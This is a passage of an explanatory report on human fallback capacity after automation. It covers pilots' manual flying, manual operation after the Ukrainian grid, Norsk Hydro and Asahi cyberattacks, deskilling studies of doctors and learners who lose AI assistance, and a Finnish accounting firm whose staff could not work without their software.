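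Regulators require pilots to have a minimum amount of recent experience. US rules let a private pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but allow a gap of only six months for flying on instruments, which takes more mental work. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and three landings in their type of aircraft within the past 90 days, which they may do in an approved simulator.

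The US requirement is low. At 2.4 landings a month, the average long-haul first officer in Haslbeck and Hoermann's experiment would make about seven in 90 days, more than twice what the rule requires. These first officers still flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The rule also sets a minimum number of takeoffs and landings rather than minutes of hand flying, and it doesn't require pilots to navigate without the computer, the skill that held up worst in the NASA study.

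Airlines regularly train and check pilots in simulators. The pilots in the 2014 experiment had four simulator sessions a year, but this training works best for failures that trainers have anticipated. At NASA, pilots whose airlines had given them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, possibly because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular on how airlines should train and manage pilots, notes that many hand-flown exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not reveal a pilot's real skill. It recommends adding surprises, such as a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

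The circular also recommends that airlines encourage crews to practice on real flights by hand-flying whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and potentially entire flights, when the captain judges conditions suitable. The extra pilots on long flights may get few turns at the controls, so airlines should make sure they get some. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Without quotas, crews are not pushed to practice in bad conditions, but inspectors have no minimum to enforce, and the circular is advisory in any case.

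### Why pilots avoid practicing on real flights

An ICAO working group concluded that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills, Massy-Beresford and Broderick reported in *ICAO Study* for Aviation Week. The group blamed training and guidance that had not kept up with the technology. In a paper submitted to ICAO's Assembly in July 2025, the United States described what is probably the same study more mildly, as raising concerns about how airlines treat manual and automated flight in training and operations.

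Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (December 2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Sunjoo Advani, who heads the consultancy International Development of Technology, presented the results at a training conference that year. Most respondents favored practicing manual flying on real flights, but some commented that many airlines discourage or even prohibit it, which helps explain why pilots don't practice more.

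Pilots also fear the flight data monitoring system, which records every flight and flags those that go outside set limits. Hand flying is less precise, so a pilot who practices is more likely to be flagged and, as one comment put it, look like one of "the bad guys". Less experienced pilots practice least. These findings are managers' impressions from a small sample of airlines, and 30% of the respondents said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. But RASG-PA describes the same fear and urges airlines to tolerate more variation in the data while crews are practicing.

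RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology with reducing the rate of fatal accidents, and a captain with 200 passengers aboard can reasonably decide not to turn it off that day. But the same decision can be reasonable on every flight. The crew that practices takes the risk and faces any awkward questions about the data, while the benefit comes on some later flight when the automation fails.

Few other delegated functions have as many safeguards against the loss of human skill. Airlines must keep licensed pilots in the cockpit, they pay for regular training, and examiners can measure performance against a standard as exact as one dot on a display. Pilots who have to take over also usually need to fly by hand only until they can land. If pilots' skills still need deliberate upkeep under these conditions, an office that no longer employs its experts should expect more trouble taking work back, though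 the pilot studies don't show how much more.

Even the reassuring result for steering applies to pilots who learned to fly well by hand before automation took over most of the work. Casner and colleagues caution that it may not hold for future pilots if their initial training emphasizes hand flying less.

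## Power grids and factories run by hand after cyberattacks

A company that loses its computers to hackers may have to work without them for months. Cyberattacks are unplanned tests of fallback capacity, and they are harsher than most drills because many systems fail at once while customers wait. The best-documented cases are not a representative sample, because they involve companies that were willing to discuss them. Many of the figures also come from the companies themselves.

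### Ukraine's electricity distributors in 2015

A regional electricity distributor delivers power to homes and businesses through substations. Each substation has circuit breakers, heavy switches that cut off a line when they open. Dispatchers in a control room normally monitor and operate the breakers remotely through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, dispatchers at three Ukrainian power distributors lost control of their screens. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that they watched hackers move the cursors, open the breakers and change the passwords to lock staff out. About 225,000 customers lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reports that more than 50 substations were affected.

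The hackers also tried to keep the power off. They wiped workstations and servers, cut the backup power to a control center and flooded a call center with fake calls. They also corrupted the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations. As SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains, this meant that a dispatcher who recovered a workstation still could not close a breaker with it. (SANS is a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC shares information about threats among North American electricity companies.)

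The distributors sent crews to the substations. The crews switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, E&E News reported, and a US Homeland Security official credited the people who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

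Restoring remote control took much longer. Idaho National Laboratory found that the distributors were still running the substations by hand more than two months later. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, also described all three as running "under constrained operations" after power returned.

Manual operation worked partly because a distribution grid needs little moment-to-moment control, far less than an aircraft does. According to SANS, a grid will keep supplying power without SCADA unless something changes its state, for example by opening a breaker. Power cuts were also common in the affected areas, so the crews had probably restored supply many times before.

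Hackers struck the Ukrainian grid again in 2016, and operators again closed breakers by hand. Without SCADA, they could not see the full state of the system, which put equipment at risk, according to *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Humphreys, 2024).

### Could a more automated grid do the same?

SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. This warning is based on the judgment of experienced engineers, not on tests. The Ukrainian distributors were also fairly automated. Dispatchers could open breakers remotely at many substations, which SANS and E-ISAC thought made the distributors attractive targets. But the distributors had kept their manual controls when they added remote control.

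Staffing may be a bigger obstacle to manual operation than equipment. Marty Edwards, who then directed the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a utility with workers in one small region than for one spread across several states. Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues proposed putting more people and nonprogrammable controls back into the most vital parts of the grid. One of the three remembered a worker who used to sleep at the substation and would change a setting when asked.

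Tom Fanning, the chief executive of the US utility Southern Company, said that the industry could run manually because "We used to do it." That shows the method exists, but not that utilities still employ enough people who have used it. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security firm Tenable, called it "a step backward" to neglect cyberdefenses in favor of manual operation, and preferred better patches and more secure code. Those measures would make an attack less likely to succeed, but a utility would still need a manual fallback if they failed.

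### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Norsk Hydro is a Norwegian aluminum company with about 35,000 employees. In a ransomware attack on March 19, 2019, hackers encrypted its files and demanded payment for the key. The attack disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Staff then took the whole network offline to stop the attack from spreading, so even plants with undamaged computers lost their shared systems. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups.

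On the first day, the plants that remelt aluminum ran normally with a lot of manual work, while several extrusion and rolling plants stopped because they could not connect to their production systems, Hydro (2019) announced. Two days after the attack, extrusion was running at about half capacity, according to Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019). Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) gives the position after nine days:

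| Part of the business | Production on March 28 |
|---|---|
| Energy | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina (the raw materials for aluminum) | Normal |
| Primary metal | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extrusion and precision tubing | 80–85% |
| Building systems | 40–50%, up from 20% |

Units making parts to individual customers' orders did worst. An extrusion plant pushes hot aluminum through a shaped tool called a die to make, for example, a window frame. Hydro had more than 50,000 dies, and workers used software to find out what to make and which die to take off the shelf. At the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, which BloombergQuint describes as the worst hit, technicians did not know what to make without the orders.

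Hydro's chief financial officer said the critical issue was finding specific orders and the recipes for fulfilling them, according to BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019). In *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an account from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil, the company's head of information security later explained that most factories could keep running at first because production did not depend directly on the shared network, but they could not continue for long without customer lists and order books.

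Some plants had paper copies, partly by luck. In Belgium, a sales manager had printed a tube plant's entire order book hours before anyone identified the attack, and the staff built a complete manual system around it. A team in Hamburg had a list of 16,000 spare parts that it had printed months earlier as part of its emergency plan. Both examples come from Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. Cressona had to ask its customers to send their orders again. Staff printed the orders using old computers from storage, and salespeople carried the pages to workers on the plant floor.

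After the ransomware attack on Norsk Hydro, retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return, according to Briggs (2019) in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. The BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* describes long-retired workers helping to run production lines "the old fashioned way", but adds that many lines had to stop. BloombergQuint reports that at Magnor, in Norway, pensioners helped to print and sort orders. If Magnor was typical, the retirees were needed mainly for their knowledge of the paperwork, since the plants still employed people who worked the machines every day.

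Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* estimates the financial impact for the year at 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner. In a separate summary, Hydro puts the total cost at around 800 million kroner, nearly a quarter of its underlying operating profit for 2019. Briggs gives a figure of about $71 million.

### Asahi in 2025

Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, lost the system that handled its orders and shipments in a ransomware attack in late September 2025. The attack did not directly affect output at its 30 Japanese factories, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, but the company-wide failure forced production to stop. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Asahi switched to taking orders in person, by phone and by fax.

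Six Asahi breweries restarted on October 2 after a cyberattack (Matsuyama and Hasebe, 2025, *Asahi Resumes Beer Supplies in Japan After Crippling Hack*). Four days later, the beer business was still making and shipping only its main brand, Super Dry, and five of the seven soft-drink plants had yet to restart (Best, 2025, *Asahi plants resume operations in wake of cyberattack*).

Published figures conflict on how much Asahi achieved by hand. In mid-November, Insurance Journal quoted a spokesperson as saying that shipments were at 10% of normal. But *Asahi beer sales recover partially after cyberattack halted shipments* (Mathieu, 2025) reports preliminary company figures that put October beer revenue at over 90% of the previous year's, with about 80% of the usual range back by the end of the month. *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (Best, 2025) puts soft-drink revenue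 at around 60% of the previous year's. The revenue figures are probably a better guide, because a brewer shipping a tenth of its normal volume could hardly have earned nine-tenths of its normal revenue. The 10% figure may describe something narrower or be a mistake.

Asahi's logistics returned to normal in February 2026, and the company planned to resume shipping its full range on April 7, more than six months after the attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Asahi Breweries to Fully Resume Shipments in April* (2026).

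### What running by hand required

Workers can take over by hand only if the equipment works without the missing computers. The equipment at the Ukrainian substations did, but some of Hydro's production lines did not. Magnor lost the software that ran its line and recovered only because a similar plant in Denmark sent a copy on a flash drive. Retired workers who remembered the old methods could not have solved that problem.

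Running the equipment by hand also requires people who have used it. None of these accounts attributes a stoppage to workers forgetting how to do their jobs. But computers had mostly taken over order handling and remote switching, while crews still visited substations and operators still ran presses. The attacks therefore did not test what happens when a company has automated the skilled work itself and let the workers go.

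Those people then need current information on paper or in some other form they can reach, which Hydro's extrusion plants and Asahi mainly lacked. Ukrainian crews needed much less, since they mostly had to find the open breakers and close them. Printed information also goes out of date. When Hydro could not run its payroll in Brazil, it repeated the previous month's payments after removing people who had left, which was about 90% accurate. An order book would presumably go out of date much faster. Printing the working information also doesn't help if people cannot read it, as may happen when an AI system holds it.

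Running by hand also requires enough staff to handle the volume. Hydro's employees worked overtime and weekends, and some took on different jobs. At Asahi, handling orders by phone and fax severely slowed operations, so a shortage of people to process orders probably held back sales even after the breweries could brew again.

### Emergency operation and lasting takeover

These companies worked by hand to keep supplying customers while technicians restored the computers, not to take a function back permanently. They could put up with arrangements that would not have lasted. Hydro made deliveries from its stocks and paid some suppliers late. Asahi cut its product range and postponed its financial results. Hydro's chief information officer said that such an attack would be "lethal" in a company whose employees were less willing to help, and even willing employees cannot work every weekend indefinitely.

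The output figures also overstate what people could do without computers. Hydro's IT team in Denmark bought a new server and 25 PCs, then quickly programmed a replacement system for four tubing plants. British staff took orders over WhatsApp and Facebook. Because these workarounds still relied on computers, the 80–85% figure for extrusion and tubing does not measure purely manual production.

Hydro's loss also does not show what a permanent return to manual work would cost, because it came from a sudden disruption. A company that planned the change could avoid some of that disruption but would have to pay for extra staff every year.

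The Ukrainian distributors came closest to a lasting return to manual operation, with crews switching equipment by hand for more than two months. To continue indefinitely, they would have needed enough crews to cover the substations day and night, a way to coordinate them without SCADA, and money to train new workers as others left.

A factory that gave up its software for good might also have to do less. People shaped aluminum long before they had computers, but according to BloombergQuint, computers have made the work much more complex. Tracking 50,000 dies on paper may never have been practical, so an extrusion plant without software would probably have to offer customers far fewer shapes.

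## Doctors and students after an AI assistant is removed

Unlike the computers that workers at Norsk Hydro and Asahi lost, an AI assistant often does some of the most skilled work in a job, such as spotting a growth in the bowel or working out why a program crashes.

People who do worse after losing an AI assistant may have lost a skill they once had, which researchers call *deskilling*. Or they may never have learned the skill, because the AI did the work that would have taught them. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human ability, calls this *never-skilling*. They may also still have the skill but try less hard because they have come to expect help. Any of these can lower a test score, but some would take an employer much longer to fix than others.

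### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor can usually remove them during the procedure. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination or to die of it, probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal Endoscopy.

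*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

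The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before their centers introduced AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterward, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centers. If the drop reflects worse detection, about 60 in every 1,000 patients had adenomas that their doctor missed but would previously have found.

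### Other explanations for the drop

The patients may have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after AI exposure. However, more than a third of cases had no recorded reason for the examination, so they could not fully adjust for it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thought it unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to a day without AI.

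The patients may also have changed. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomized trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that such trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. Zhou found this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

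The doctors may also have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors rushed or tired. But those figures exclude screening colonoscopies, which had stopped, so total workload probably rose by less. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have helped show whether they were rushed.

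Some of the drop could be chance. The two centers with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which is what would happen if their first few months had been unusually good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also finds real skill loss hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in the study's other measures, but this is weaker evidence against skill loss than it seems. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

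Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI. People who stop practicing a skill altogether usually take months to lose much accuracy, so it would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a fifth of their ability to find adenomas in three months of partial practice. Reduced attention could lower their detection rate much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

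### Letters and replies

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that doctors were reallocating their skills rather than losing them. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths might spend less time scanning each image and more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They had no data showing that the Polish doctors did this. They recommended that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI off and track performance separately with and without it.

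In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried more about trainees. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI, and argued that doctors may wait for its markings instead of searching. A trainee who learns this way might never develop an expert's search habits.

Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed better trials "to determine whether this effect is genuine". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

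### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese center for three years after the center installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched on patient characteristics. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates showed no significant change.

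An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal" but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some harm from the AI.

The Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is closer to a test of taking AI away. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the growth is an adenoma.

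| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after giving up AI than before using it. Among the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. But the less experienced doctors had more practice by the last phase, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies during that phase. The experienced doctors had not benefited from the AI, so they may not have relied on it much.

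Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop among the Polish doctors may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. This is plausible, because the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the Norwegian study did not test doctors without AI during the middle phase, so it is unclear whether their unaided detection fell and then recovered or never fell at all.

### When help disappears without warning

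Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, although most have involved short tasks with little at stake. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. In the first, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI chatbot that already had the answers, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on getting it right.

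| Task | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the people who worked alone and only 3% of those with AI, which made the group that worked alone look more able. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for fractions.

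Reduced effort is a better explanation than deskilling, since people are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. If the people who had used AI would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half the gap in each experiment. They may also have tried less hard on the problems they did attempt. But some probably skipped problems because they couldn't solve them, and the difference in skipping in the second experiment was small enough to be due to chance. The people without AI had also just practiced similar problems on their own, which may have helped them.

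How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as people who had never had AI. The groups had scored similarly on the opening test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers.

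Not every experiment finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI on a task did no worse when they answered questions about it without AI, and they kept some of the benefit. But the questions were about the same problem, so the experiment did not test whether they could solve a new one.

### Skills people never acquire

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers as they learned Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The programmers used Python every week but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All of them could search the web, but only half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

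The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The largest gap was in debugging (finding and fixing errors). Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught the programmers without AI how the library worked. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average.

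The four programmers who simply had the AI write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are small, and the programmers chose their own approach. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a week later. The participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish quickly, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

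A larger trial by Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern among nearly 1,000 high school students. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor got 48% better grades on math practice but did 17% worse than other students on an exam without it. The review cautions that some drops of this kind may reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions rather than a failure to learn. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the harm.

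Employers may not notice that their staff have failed to learn a skill, because the staff do good work with the AI. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people later did worse on their own than their performance with AI suggested. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). A manager who relies on people's usual output to choose who takes charge after an AI system fails could therefore pick the wrong people.

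### How long recovery would take

Someone who has only been trying less hard might recover quickly once they know that the help is gone and the work matters. Someone who has lost a skill needs practice, but can relearn it faster than a person learning it for the first time. Someone who never acquired the skill needs full training.

None of these studies measured how long recovery takes. Liu and colleagues tested people on only three problems after removing the AI, and don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Shen and Tamkin did not retrain their programmers to see how quickly they caught up. Pedersen and colleagues followed doctors after the AI was removed, but had not first established that the doctors' unaided performance had fallen.

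*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) lists recovery time among the things researchers still need to measure. It proposes giving an AI checking tool to teams in random order and periodically testing them without it, which would separate the effect of AI from changes in the work over time. If researchers then withdrew the tool and kept testing for several weeks, they could also see whether performance recovered at once, improved gradually with practice or stayed low until someone taught the missing skill.

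## An accounting firm that switched off its software

In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm took away software that its accountants had relied on for years. The accountants then found they could no longer do the work themselves. The firm, which researchers call AccComp to keep it anonymous, had nearly 1,000 employees and did the bookkeeping for other companies, including energy companies with complicated accounts.

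Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it, after more interviews, in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024). But it did a skilled part of a professional's job almost without error, so losing it was more like losing a capable AI system than the cyberattacks on Norsk Hydro and Asahi were.

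### Why the work is difficult

A fixed asset is something a company buys for long-term use, such as a machine or a building. The company usually spreads the price over several years instead of counting it all as an expense at once. Accountants call each year's share *depreciation*.

Finnish companies calculate depreciation twice. In their books, they commonly write off an equal amount every year, according to a Microsoft help page. For tax, they can deduct up to 25% of the remaining value, according to the Finnish Tax Administration's *Purchase prices of assets, deducted fully or through depreciation*. Suppose a company's only machine costs €64,000 and should last eight years, and the company takes the largest deduction every year.

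| Year | Depreciation in the books | Tax deduction | Difference that year | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000 | €16,000 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2 | €8,000 | €12,000 | €4,000 | €12,000 |
| 3 | €8,000 | €9,000 | €1,000 | €13,000 |
| 4 | €8,000 | €6,750 | −€1,250 | €11,750 |

To claim the larger deduction, the company must also record the difference in a separate account in its books. If its accountants forgot to do this for two years, the books would be wrong by €12,000 on this machine alone. The total difference shrinks from the fourth year, and by the end of the seventh the company has written off €543 more in its books than the tax rules allow. It must then report the excess on another form and deduct it in a later year.

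Real clients own many assets, bought at different times. Tax law pools all of a company's machinery into one balance and sets other rates for buildings, such as 7% for factories and 4% for offices. The rules also change. From 2020 to 2025, companies could deduct up to 50% of the price of new machinery. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the law and the tax agency give little practical guidance on matching the two sets of figures, so accountants learn mainly by doing. A mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace to its source.

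### Years of reliable software

AccComp's accountants had used a module in the firm's general business software, which left them with a lot of manual work. The new program needed only the price of each asset and the method of depreciation. It calculated both sets of figures and produced a report laid out like the tax agency's form. The vendor updated it whenever tax law changed. The program also supplied answers to questions that the tax agency was likely to ask, and one accountant pasted them into her replies.

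The two papers disagree on how long AccComp used the program. The first reports more than a decade, from 2005 to 2015, and the second reports seven years, from 2008. The shorter period is probably right, because the second paper draws on repeated interviews with the team leader who managed the program's introduction just after joining the firm. Even seven years is longer than almost any gap in the experiments on skill decay.

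AccComp took precautions, but nobody tested whether the accountants could still do the work themselves. The firm appointed one accountant as the "key user", who attended outside courses and then taught the others. The program could show how it had reached a figure, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. The vendor offered training, but outside courses were compulsory only for the key user. Amy, one of the accountants (all names are pseudonyms), recalled often tuning out during internal training because the program already dealt with whatever the trainer was explaining.

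### The switch-off

AccComp's managers wanted one standard system for all the firm's accounting, so they dropped both the fixed-asset program and the general system it worked alongside. The replacement had no special functions for fixed assets. As a side effect of the switch, the accountants had to calculate depreciation in Excel.

The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but they did not know everything the old program did, so they could not give a full list. The planners left out what they thought was a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the depreciation differences. The key user, unhappy with the decision to drop the program, left the firm soon afterward.

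For some time, nobody recorded the differences. Then clients and the tax agency began asking why AccComp's balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. One accountant remembered noticing the problem after a year, but the 2018 paper says that two years of entries were missing. The accountants could not correct the records themselves, so AccComp called in the vendor's consultants, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. An accountant said that AccComp would otherwise have faced sanctions.

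### Why nobody noticed sooner

The reports were correct whether or not the accountants understood them. The firm's frequent exchanges with the tax agency over errors and unclear entries almost stopped after the program arrived, and auditors had no complaints. Managers could see that the work took less time and that nothing was going wrong, so they had no obvious reason to pay for practice. The head of the department, who knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where the numbers in a tax report came from. She was surprised that the accountant could only answer that they came from the program's report.

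Neither the accountants nor their managers could see the loss. The accountants never had to attempt the work, so they never failed at it, and they did not know that some of the steps existed. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, told the researchers there had been no danger because the program worked. If it had made a visible mistake every few months, she and her colleagues would have had to investigate and would probably have kept more of their skill. Bainbridge likewise warned that the most reliable automation may require the most training.

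The researchers learned of the case by luck, when an accountant mentioned it in passing, team member Esko Penttinen says in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI...*, an interview by Athow (2025). He adds that organizations are usually reluctant to discuss such failures. Other firms may have lost the same skills without knowing it, because they still have their software, but one case found by chance can't show how many.

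### The feedback model

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened with a model from system dynamics, which traces how the parts of an organization affect one another in loops. The model begins with a burdensome task. People can lighten the burden slowly, by doing the work attentively until they become good at it, or immediately, by giving it to software.

Relying on software that works well makes people complacent, meaning that they assume all is well without checking. They then pay less attention to the work in three ways:

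- They stop following what the software does at each step.
- They stop keeping their own knowledge up to date, for instance by learning new tax rules.
- They stop checking the results.

As people pay less attention, they forget what they knew and don't learn what has changed. The task would then be harder for them to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. Relying on it more makes them more complacent, so they pay even less attention.

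A second feedback loop involves management. Because the software frees up time and improves the firm's performance, managers also become complacent and stop enforcing training, so the staff pay even less attention. Professional standards can counteract this by requiring a firm to keep its staff competent, but at AccComp they were too weak to do so. Accountants sent off their clients' tax reports unchecked even though they were legally responsible for them.

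The program could explain its figures, and accountants could have studied the explanations to keep their skills. But the researchers think that knowing the explanations were available made people more comfortable relying on the program. A company may therefore gain little from buying an AI system with good explanations unless it also makes its staff use them.

The interviews support the first part of the loop well. Several accountants described trusting the program, ignoring training and no longer checking reports. The evidence that lost skill increased their reliance is weaker, because the program did nearly all the work from the start and left little room for reliance to grow. After the switch-off, the accountants pleaded for automation in the new system, as the model predicts, but they might have done so anyway because they had always found the work tedious. The model is not quantitative,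 so a manager can use it to look for warning signs but not to predict when a team will lose the ability to work without the program.

With machine learning, the loop may also affect the software. University of Passau's *The AI knowledge trap* (2026) summarizes a theory by Jin Gerlach and Don Lange that AI models go out of date and need human experts to update them, while the use of AI makes those experts scarcer. The theory is based on earlier research and includes no new data. AccComp avoided this problem because the vendor's staff understood the tax rules and kept the program current.

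### What the interviews can establish

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. Only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves.

All of this evidence comes from one firm. The first interviews took place the year after the switch-off, so the researchers relied on people's memories of what they had once been able to do. No one measured the accountants' skill before, during or after the years of automation. The four interviewees gave consistent accounts, but they were colleagues who had been through the same crisis. The researchers also showed their model to four professionals at two other accounting companies, who recognized the problem, which makes the model more plausible but doesn't test it.

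The firm's loss also had several causes. Sue had done the work before the program arrived and had lost the skill. Amy had never done it by hand, according to the 2018 paper, so she had no skill to lose. The key user had kept the knowledge but taken it elsewhere. Excel may also have been harder to use than the module the accountants had before the program, so some of their trouble may have come from an unfamiliar method. The case is good evidence that the firm lost its ability to do the work, but not of how much skill any one accountant lost.

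### Relearning the work

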